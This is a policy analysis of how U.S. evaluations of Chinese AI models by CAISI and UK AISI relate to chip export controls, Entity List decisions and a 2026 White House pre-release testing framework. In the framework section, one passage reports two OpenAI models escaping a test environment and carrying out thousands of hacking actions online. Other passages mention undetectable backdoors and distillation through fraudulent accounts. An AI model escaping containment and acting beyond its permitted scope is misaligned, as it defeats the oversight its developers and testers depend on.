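No chip rule or licensing decision is known to cite a CAISI result. By January 2026 CAISI, which was in the same department as BIS, had published evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. But BIS mentions neither in its explanation of the H200 policy, and refers instead to the need to maintain American technological superiority and the supply of chips to American customers.

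The reasons given for the November rule were also about chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, refers to making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. Neither passage covers how good those companies' models are. BIS also credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so the people who wrote it and those who tested the models were not in the same department.

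A scandal may have affected the timing of the Commerce Department's remote access rule more than any evaluation did. The rule came days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive, amid reports about his ties to an associate at Megaspeed, a Chinese company. Johnson writes that the associate reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes it as "long-awaited" and suggests that it could help the department answer its critics.

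Congress has also made little use of CAISI's evaluations in this debate. On 28 January 2026 Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick to ask for strict enforcement of the H200 policy (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Lutnick's department had published CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation four months earlier, but the letter instead cites tests of DeepSeek's R1 by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive requests made R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws.

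Moolenaar used CrowdStrike's finding to argue for restrictions on Chinese models inside the United States, where the finding is relevant. He based his argument about chips on Nvidia's internal records, which describe how its engineers helped DeepSeek train V3 efficiently on H800s. He noted that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial customer, and that Chinese military bodies were later reported to be using DeepSeek's models. He argued that if Nvidia could not foresee that use, there is little reason to trust an exporter's promise that H200s would not be used by the military.

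Legislators have good reason to prefer company records in arguments over chip exports. A benchmark score measures what a finished model can do, but it does not show which chips the developer trained it on or how the developer got them.

### Four conclusions from one gap

Estimates of the gap for 2026 range from about two months to eight, so a debater can describe it as small or large. Both descriptions have been used, or could be used, to argue for opposite policies.

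| The gap is | Conclusion | Who has argued something close to it | What would also have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Controls work | Select Committee, April 2026 | The gap would be smaller without controls |
| Small | Controls must be tightened | Select Committee, April 2025 | Tighter controls would widen it |
| Small | Controls have failed | Gomes, in a milder form | The gap would be about as small without controls |
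| Large | Chip sales are safe | BIS, about chips and not models | The gap would stay large after the sales |

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP published another report, on how China obtains AI technology. It argued that China's difficulties in making chips lead to "lagging model capabilities", and that export controls had worked where governments applied them early and broadly. Its best example is from 2019, when the first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The committee says that Chinese factories still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale.

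A year earlier, the same committee had based its argument on a U.S. lead of only three months. It called DeepSeek a warning that China could innovate rapidly "despite U.S. efforts to stop them". The committee asked for tighter controls in both years, so the size of the gap evidently did not determine its position. Its other reasons, including smuggling cases and a legal way to rent chips abroad, are better evidence for tighter controls than either description of the gap.

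Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites the small gap as evidence against relying on export controls. He writes that DeepSeek built R1 under severe hardware restrictions, so export controls alone are "insufficient" to prevent highly capable models from emerging. This is a narrower claim than saying the controls failed, since a restriction that delays a rival by six months has had an effect even if the rival eventually succeeds.

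Bolder versions of the argument were common after R1 came out. *DeepSeek*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found some merit in the claim that the controls had not restrained Chinese AI, but rejected the claim that developers no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips. DeepSeek's well-known training cost is 2.788 million hours of H800 time multiplied by $2 an hour. It covers only the final successful training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

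The argument that a large American lead makes chip sales safe is harder to find in official documents. BIS comes closest in its rule on H200 sales, which says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Lutnick said in September 2025 that American AI "dominates", but the rule cites neither his remark nor the evaluation behind it.

A gap measured between American and Chinese models before the H200 sales is weak evidence of the gap afterwards. The Select Committee cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI companies. American officials put Huawei's production of advanced AI chips in 2025 at no more than about 200,000. If both figures are right, the sales could supply twice as many chips as Huawei made that year. Wei Shaojun, a Chinese industry official, said, "The purpose of importing is to catch up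 better."

### When a gap supports a policy

A finding supports a policy only when it would be less likely if the policy's premise were false. If testers would probably have found the same gap either way, the finding is little evidence for or against the premise.

Suppose that an official wants to know whether chip controls are delaying Chinese developers by several months. Call this premise H, and call a measured gap of six months or more E. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H once the official has seen E:

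P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

The numbers that follow are invented. The official starts out undecided, so P(H) is 50 per cent. If the controls cause a long delay, the official sees a 60 per cent chance that testers will find a gap of at least six months. The chance is below 100 per cent because smuggling, distillation or an easy set of tests could make the gap look smaller. If the controls cause little delay, the official still sees a 40 per cent chance of a gap that large, because American companies started earlier and have more money.

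A large gap then raises the probability that the controls work from 50 to 60 per cent, while a small gap lowers it to 40 per cent. Either result should change the official's view a little, but the question remains far from settled.

Other evidence could change the official's estimate much more. For example, investigators might obtain internal records showing that a Chinese developer postponed a model because it could not get enough chips. If the official thinks such a record is 50 per cent likely when the controls are constraining developers and 5 per cent likely when they are not, finding one raises the probability that the controls are constraining them from 50 to 91 per cent. The estimate changes more entirely because such a record would be so unlikely if the controls were not constraining developers.

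The calculation also shows that a large gap and a small gap can't both be evidence that controls delay China. If a large gap makes that more likely, a small gap must make it less likely. Someone may still want tighter controls after seeing a small gap, perhaps because losing the lead now seems more harmful, but that judgement about the stakes is not evidence that tighter controls would work.

The measurements also weaken the inference. The estimates for DeepSeek V4 fall on both sides of six months, so the official would become more or less confident in the controls depending only on which tests were used.

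A trend would be more informative than a single gap, especially if it started before the controls began in October 2022. CAISI published its first evaluation of a Chinese model nearly three years later, so it has no results from before the controls. Even a long series of evaluations would not show how good Chinese models would now be if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips to China all along, which is the most important comparison for the argument.

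### Other explanations for the size of the gap

A chip shortage is a plausible reason for Chinese models to lag. The Select Committee cites an estimate that the United States and its partners can make 35 to 38 times as many advanced logic chips as China, after adjusting for quality. But several other factors also affect how far the models lag, and each would call for a different policy.

Smuggling narrows the gap in computing power despite the export rules. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The committee also relays a report that DeepSeek was developing its next major model, presumably V4, on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from export to China. A senior American official confirmed this to Reuters. If it is true,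 V4's results partly reflect failures of enforcement and cannot show how well a Chinese developer would do if the controls held.

Renting chips abroad had a similar effect but was legal. ByteDance reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, more than 60 times the threshold in the November rule. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia. A small gap between American and Chinese models that resulted from renting would support the November rule, not the claim that chip controls are pointless.

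Chip controls do not directly stop distillation. The committee cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If distillation is what keeps Chinese models close to American ones in capability, better account checks would do more to widen the gap than a stricter cap on the performance of exported chips.

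The evidence about DeepSeek's early models is less clear. In testimony to the committee, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute repeated its 2025 conclusion about R1. He wrote that distillation had been so substantial that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. But he wrote that DeepSeek's researchers had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples, whereas the committee had described dozens of accounts. ChatGPT text on the web could also explain why V3 identified itself as ChatGPT, as it could R1's phrasing.

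Efficiency is another explanation, and DeepSeek's own figures support it. If the company had 10,000 H800s, as SemiAnalysis estimated, it could have completed V3's final training run in under 12 days without any smuggled chips. Nvidia's engineers contributed to this efficiency, according to records Moolenaar cites, so restricting technical support might have slowed DeepSeek more than restricting chips. Chips still matter, because DeepSeek published many of its methods, and an American company with ten times the chips can use them too.

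Export controls can do less about talent than about the other causes of a model's performance. The Select Committee accepts that China has some of the world's best AI engineers. They would presumably still build good models with somewhat worse equipment.

These causes add up, which makes it hard to work backwards from a gap to any one of them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a related problem, namely how soon a rival can match a capability that its developer withholds. The rival has several independent routes, such as its own research, theft and distillation, and each has a constant chance per year of succeeding. The rates add together, and the average wait is one divided by their sum:

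λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ, and expected time = 1/λ.

In another invented case, a Chinese developer matches each American advance after six months on average, so the rates for its separate routes must add up to 2 per year. If its own research contributes 0.8, distillation 0.4, and smuggled or rented chips 0.8, closing off those chips leaves 1.2 and lengthens the wait to ten months. But if research contributes 1.4, distillation 0.4, and the chips only 0.2, closing them off leaves 1.8 and lengthens the wait by less than three weeks. Before the cutoff, a tester would measure a six-month lag in both cases. Real routes are less independent than the model assumes, since a developer needs chips to train on distilled answers.

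### Chinese AI developers and the Entity List

Entity List decisions are different because the Commerce Department has to give reasons for acting against a particular organisation. When it listed Zhipu in January 2025, it said that the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Benchmark scores would not have established or refuted that claim, which was about what Zhipu did and for whom.

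The listing does not appear to have crippled Zhipu. By September 2025 its newest model could run on processors from the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Moore Threads, according to a Chinese press report that the Select Committee cites. CAISI also judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 closer to the American models than V4 from DeepSeek, which was not on the list. This comparison suggests that being on the list was not the main thing holding either company back. It doesn't show that the listing had no effect, because the two estimates came from different tests and DeepSeek could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips either.

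In its April 2026 report, the Select Committee asked Congress to direct BIS to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax too, with a presumption that officials would refuse licences. The committee cited distillation campaigns that American companies had reported. The administration had listed none of the three by 20 November.

The account records behind those reports could meet the legal requirement for specific facts, if the American companies let officials use them. The evidence of Chinese military use is more ambiguous. Moolenaar's letter cites procurement records showing DeepSeek models in military hospitals and mobilisation offices. Since the military could have downloaded the weights itself, Commerce would have a stronger case if it could show that DeepSeek adapted a model for the military or supported its use.

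A listing would also affect DeepSeek's chip supply less than it might seem, because the company already needs a licence for advanced processors. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that this requirement applies to companies based in China wherever they take delivery. A listing would probably have more effect on DeepSeek's access to less advanced chips, which Chinese companies can otherwise buy freely, and to the kind of engineering help Nvidia gave it with V3.

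## Were the evaluations designed to inform decisions or to justify them?

No chip rule and few of the bans relied on a model evaluation, so CAISI's work did not cause most of the decisions people associate with it. Critics argue instead that the government used the evaluations to justify a policy it had already chosen. CAISI's instructions give that claim some support, but several of its published results are hard to reconcile with it.

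### CAISI's instructions

In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to compare the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems". It was less even-handed about security. It asked CAISI to assess the security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" that might come with adversaries' systems, but did not ask it to look for American influence in American ones. It did ask for tests of hacking, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers, presumably mostly American ones.

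Lutnick also said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". A tester that is supposed to help one competitor has a conflict of interest, even if its staff are scrupulous. In the same statement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Four months later, Hartford made much the same complaint about Lutnick's own department, telling it not to "dress up protectionism as security research".

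The department also expected CAISI to work regularly with BIS, though the chip rules show no sign that the two worked together on China.

The White House was more specific in July, when the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told CAISI to research Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". This instruction named both the country and the fault to look for. When NIST announced the DeepSeek results, it wrote only that the plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Omitting the reference to talking points and censorship made the instruction sound more like a request for a general product test.

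The instruction comes right after one about procurement, in a chapter on free speech. The White House wanted agencies to buy only from developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A test of political slant could help a contracting officer apply that rule, but the officer cannot use CAISI's one-sided test to determine whether an American model is objective. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* asked whether declaring that any model objectively reflects truth was not itself "a social engineering agenda". The article welcomed the evaluations of Chinese models, and ChinaTalk had been running its own since early 2023.

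Beijing openly requires developers to follow its "core socialist values", so testing Chinese models for Communist Party positions is not evidence of bad faith. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* describes a government memo on similar tests by other officials, at the State and Commerce Departments, who asked the models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. According to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, the officials scored Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 on whether they engaged with a question and on how closely their answers followed Beijing's line.

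The security worry also predated the Action Plan. In testimony to Congress in April 2025, Tim Fist warned that developers could build in backdoors "that we have no good way of detecting". He thought the risks were probably not acute as long as people used Chinese models only in chatbots. His view was more measured than that of most legislators at the time, and it gave the government a good reason to start testing the models before people used them for more than chatbots.

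The Action Plan also gave the government a stake in the outcome. The White House wrote that open models had "geostrategic value" and that America needed leading ones "founded on American values". The White House was therefore promoting American competitors to the Chinese open models it asked CAISI to judge.

### Six signs of an evaluation's purpose

Outsiders cannot observe motives, so they have to judge an evaluation's purpose by its procedure. If officials want an evaluation to inform a decision, they should get the results before they decide and state in advance what result would change their minds. The testers should run the same tests on American models and examine the version of the product that the government restricts. They should also publish results that their own government would rather not see, and let outsiders reproduce the work.

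Timing alone is weak evidence that an evaluation was designed to justify a ban, since a government can reasonably block an app first and study it afterwards. The absence of any stated threshold is more serious because it lets officials present almost any result as support for a decision they had already made.

| Test | CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | South Korea's privacy regulator on DeepSeek, April 2025 |
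|---|---|---|---|
| Did it come before the decision? | After the device bans, but before the defence act and the DHS order | After officials began discussing limits on Chinese models, but before any action | After the ministries' blocks, but before the app's return |
| Did officials state in advance what result would change the decision? | No | No | Partly: privacy law set the standard, and the company could comply |
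| Did American products face the same tests? | Yes, but the political test counted only Chinese claims | Yes, with the American models' safeguards off | Not together, but the regulator had inspected American services the year before |
| Was the version tested the version restricted? | No for app bans; yes for rules that cover the weights | No restriction on K3 was in force | Yes for the app |
| Can outsiders reproduce it? | Partly: some benchmarks are private | Partly: one main benchmark is public | No, but DeepSeek explained the transfers instead of denying them |
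| Did the testers publish unwelcome results? | Partly: in the scores, but not in the summary | Yes | Yes, including fixes that DeepSeek had made |

The Korean investigation is the best example of an evaluation that informed a decision, largely because the regulator had to decide whether to let the app back into the stores. Its findings had no formal bearing on the ministries' blocks.

CAISI had no such decision to inform. Nobody in Congress or the White House had said, for example, that agencies could run DeepSeek's weights if the model resisted hijacking about as well as gpt-oss did. CAISI could not have promised this itself, so the missing threshold is more a fault in how officials used the evaluation than in how CAISI designed it.

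The K3 assessment shows why "the same tests" can be an unreliable standard. Switching off the American models' outer safeguards made sense for comparing hacking skill. But UK AISI and CAISI also reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and they gave no matching result for the publicly available versions of the American models, so readers cannot compare the safeguards.

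Outsiders could repeat only about half of the K3 comparison. ExploitBench is public, so anyone with enough processors could run K3 on it once Moonshot had released the weights. But the institutes did not name the leading American models, and the public versions of those models have their safeguards on.

It is also hard to say which results are unwelcome. K3's low hacking scores were awkward for officials who wanted new restrictions but useful to those who wanted to show that America was ahead.

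### The evidence for justification

Hartford makes the accusation most bluntly, calling the DeepSeek report a "hit piece" and "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". He argues that it would not exist if Chinese models did not threaten American companies' market share. He labels these conclusions about motive as his opinion.

The market-share argument proves little, because any tester with limited staff would start with the most widely used Chinese model, whether the aim was to protect Americans or American companies. Hartford makes a stronger argument by reversing the roles. He thinks Americans would call it protectionism if China published a government report calling Meta's Llama weights surveillance tools because they were vulnerable to jailbreaking. They probably would, but the comparison is unfair in one respect, since none of the findings NIST announced described DeepSeek's weights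 as surveillance tools.

CAISI's choice of subjects is stronger evidence. Its known published evaluations from September 2025 onwards were about Chinese models, with American ones used for comparison. It published on three more Chinese models after the June 2026 order to stop. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes that order as a pause while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. An innocent explanation for the focus on Chinese models is that American companies share their models voluntarily and might stop if CAISI publicised every weakness. Even so, the public got detailed reports on the failings of one country's models.

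Some of CAISI's defenders also value it for reasons that its critics would cite against it. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing. He praised it for highlighting "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compared with American ones, and for research that helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He also argued that open findings help researchers. Warning buyers is a legitimate use of test results, but businesses can rely on a tester only if it is also free to tell them that a particular Chinese platform is safe.

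Carvao (2025) saw the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as CAISI as a choice between two visions of AI governance. One stresses long-term risk and public accountability, while the other puts "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The article was published in July 2025, before CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek, so it is evidence about the priorities of CAISI's superiors, not the quality of its tests.

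CAISI is also not well protected from those superiors. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, in part because the administration dislikes Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

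Political control of this kind makes evaluations easier to misuse, but it is less clear that the White House wanted to misuse these. If officials had valued CAISI mainly as a source of material against China, they would have had little reason to tell it to stop publishing. Budd cited two of the reports on Chinese models as examples of what the country would lose, so he evidently feared that the order would end those too.

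The procurement laws name companies or countries, and no test result could lift them. This shows that legislators did not need the evaluations, and perhaps that some would have ignored a favourable one. But Congress wrote the laws, not CAISI, so they are not evidence that CAISI's staff chose a particular hijacking test to justify a ban.

### The evidence for information

The strongest evidence that the evaluations were designed to inform decisions is that CAISI reported a cost advantage for DeepSeek V4. After the unfavourable cost comparison of 2025, it listed among its key findings that V4 was more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability. Depending on the benchmark, V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper than its American reference model to 41 per cent more expensive.

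CAISI's method makes this finding more convincing. CAISI ruled out American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American option and therefore the hardest comparison for DeepSeek. CAISI published the result even though V4 won.

Because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, it also could not drop those on which V4 did well, such as the mathematics contests. In July, CAISI published GLM-5.2's good results on hacking and on resistance to hijacking, which do not support the argument that Chinese models are both far behind and unsafe.

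These results are limited evidence of good faith because they all come from 2026, while the critics mainly criticise the September 2025 report. NIST's summary of that report includes no finding in DeepSeek's favour, although its V3.1 model outscored the American open model gpt-oss on most of the benchmarks for which NIST later listed scores. CAISI may have become more careful after the criticism, or DeepSeek may have had fewer strengths to report in 2025.

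The work with Britain also counts in CAISI's favour. UK AISI answers to a different government and would have had to put its name to any distortion in the K3 assessment. It has also estimated DeepSeek V4's lag on short hacking tasks, and its figure is shorter than CAISI's for the model's overall lag. The two figures measure different things, but the institutes do not appear to have agreed on a message. Britain is a close American ally, though, so a joint report is less independent than one from, say, a Korean or Indian institute would be.

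The K3 result came as officials were again discussing restrictions. A finding that K3 matched the best American hacking models would have greatly strengthened the case for restrictions. The institutes instead found it well behind, while also reporting its one success in the simulated network attack.

CAISI has at least one arrangement meant to serve buyers directly. According to NIST, CAISI signed an agreement with the GSA to support evaluation "at the stage of federal procurement" for USAi, the GSA's shared AI service for agencies. The agreement could eventually make test results a regular part of purchasing. For now, it would presumably help agencies choose mostly among American models, since the law or a DHS order already excludes DeepSeek's models regardless of their scores.

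Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes Chris Fall, who became CAISI's director after Burns, as saying that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI. Any director would say that, so it is much weaker evidence than the published finding on V4's cost.

### The testers and the politicians

Distinguishing the people who ran the tests from those who announced and quoted the results makes the two readings easier to reconcile. CAISI's staff chose the benchmarks, ran the models and wrote the caveats. According to MeriTalk, they stressed that the DeepSeek results were preliminary and were not an endorsement of any system. Lutnick introduced the same results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

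NIST itself blurred this separation by placing Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement above the findings in its announcement. Most readers never open a technical report, so they would have read his conclusion before any of the evidence. An agency that wanted to protect its reputation for neutrality would publish the findings alone and let the Secretary issue a separate press release.

In response to the K3 assessment, Lutnick posted that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and credited American innovators. If K3 had done well, officials could have cited the score as proof that Chinese models were dangerous and needed restricting. Since somebody in the administration could have used either result, Lutnick's use of this one does not show that the institutes were aiming for it.

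CAISI's staff probably designed their tests to measure real differences between models. The officials above them chose Chinese models as the subjects and presented the first results as a national victory. A buyer can therefore put a fair amount of trust in a CAISI score while being suspicious of the press statement that comes with it. The choice of models is harder to correct for, because a buyer cannot compare a Chinese model's published weaknesses with those CAISI found in an American model but did not publish.

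### The August 2026 testing framework

In the summer of 2026 the White House set up a way to test American models before release, which makes it possible to check whether it holds them to the same standard as Chinese models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. It also told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability. Senator Budd's office notes that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

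Officials showed the framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. During a pre-release review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. The framework excludes open models and is not meant to restrict them after release.

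Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the exemption covered American open-weight models, whereas Axios wrote that it covered open models in general. The difference has little practical effect, because Xinhua also reported that the framework applied only to closed American models, which left out Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it depended on companies that wanted to cooperate with Washington.

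On paper, the White House treated closed American models more strictly than any Chinese model. It had good reason to start with the American models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cites an analysis by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which found that two OpenAI models had carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July after escaping a test environment. Officials who only wanted to embarrass China would probably not have made OpenAI's products their priority.

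The treatment of open models is less even. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights were due to be released and published the results. Under the August framework, an American company could release an open-weight model with the same hacking ability without any government test. This difference is hard to defend on security grounds. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) points out that a powerful open model is difficult to recall after release. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones, whatever country they come from.

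The explicit exemption for open models suggests that officials had a purpose beyond sparing weaker models from testing. The exemption could be defended on the ground that American open models were not yet dangerous enough to need testing, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that open models did not yet match the top American ones. But the framework already applied only to state-of-the-art models, so weaker ones would have been exempt without a special rule for open weights.

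Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may have wanted more American open models after the excitement over the Chinese ones. That would fit the White House's Action Plan, which had promised open models a "supportive environment" a year earlier. It would also have pleased Nvidia, whose staff took part in the meetings on the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had met Lutnick and Trump the week before. The timing does not prove that he obtained the exemption, and the policy was favorable to open models before he arrived.

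Some critics thought the exemption would help China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlapped heavily, and that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. If these critics are right, the framework is poor evidence for Hartford's theory that Washington is protecting the companies that sell closed models. It fits better with an administration that wanted open models to flourish and to be American.

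People from several political camps objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, called the decision not to publish the framework disappointing. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for a copy. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

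Secrecy also makes the comparison between the two countries' models lopsided. Outsiders can download K3 and check at least some of what CAISI reported about it, but they cannot check a classified assessment of an unreleased American model. If an official later cites such assessments to claim that American models are safer, nobody outside the government and the companies will be able to tell whether the claim is true.

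The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models, Mitchell reported. Nine days later, PYMNTS relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capability. That would remove most of the difference in testing, but not necessarily the difference in publicity. The government could still keep its findings on an American open model secret while publishing those on a Chinese one.
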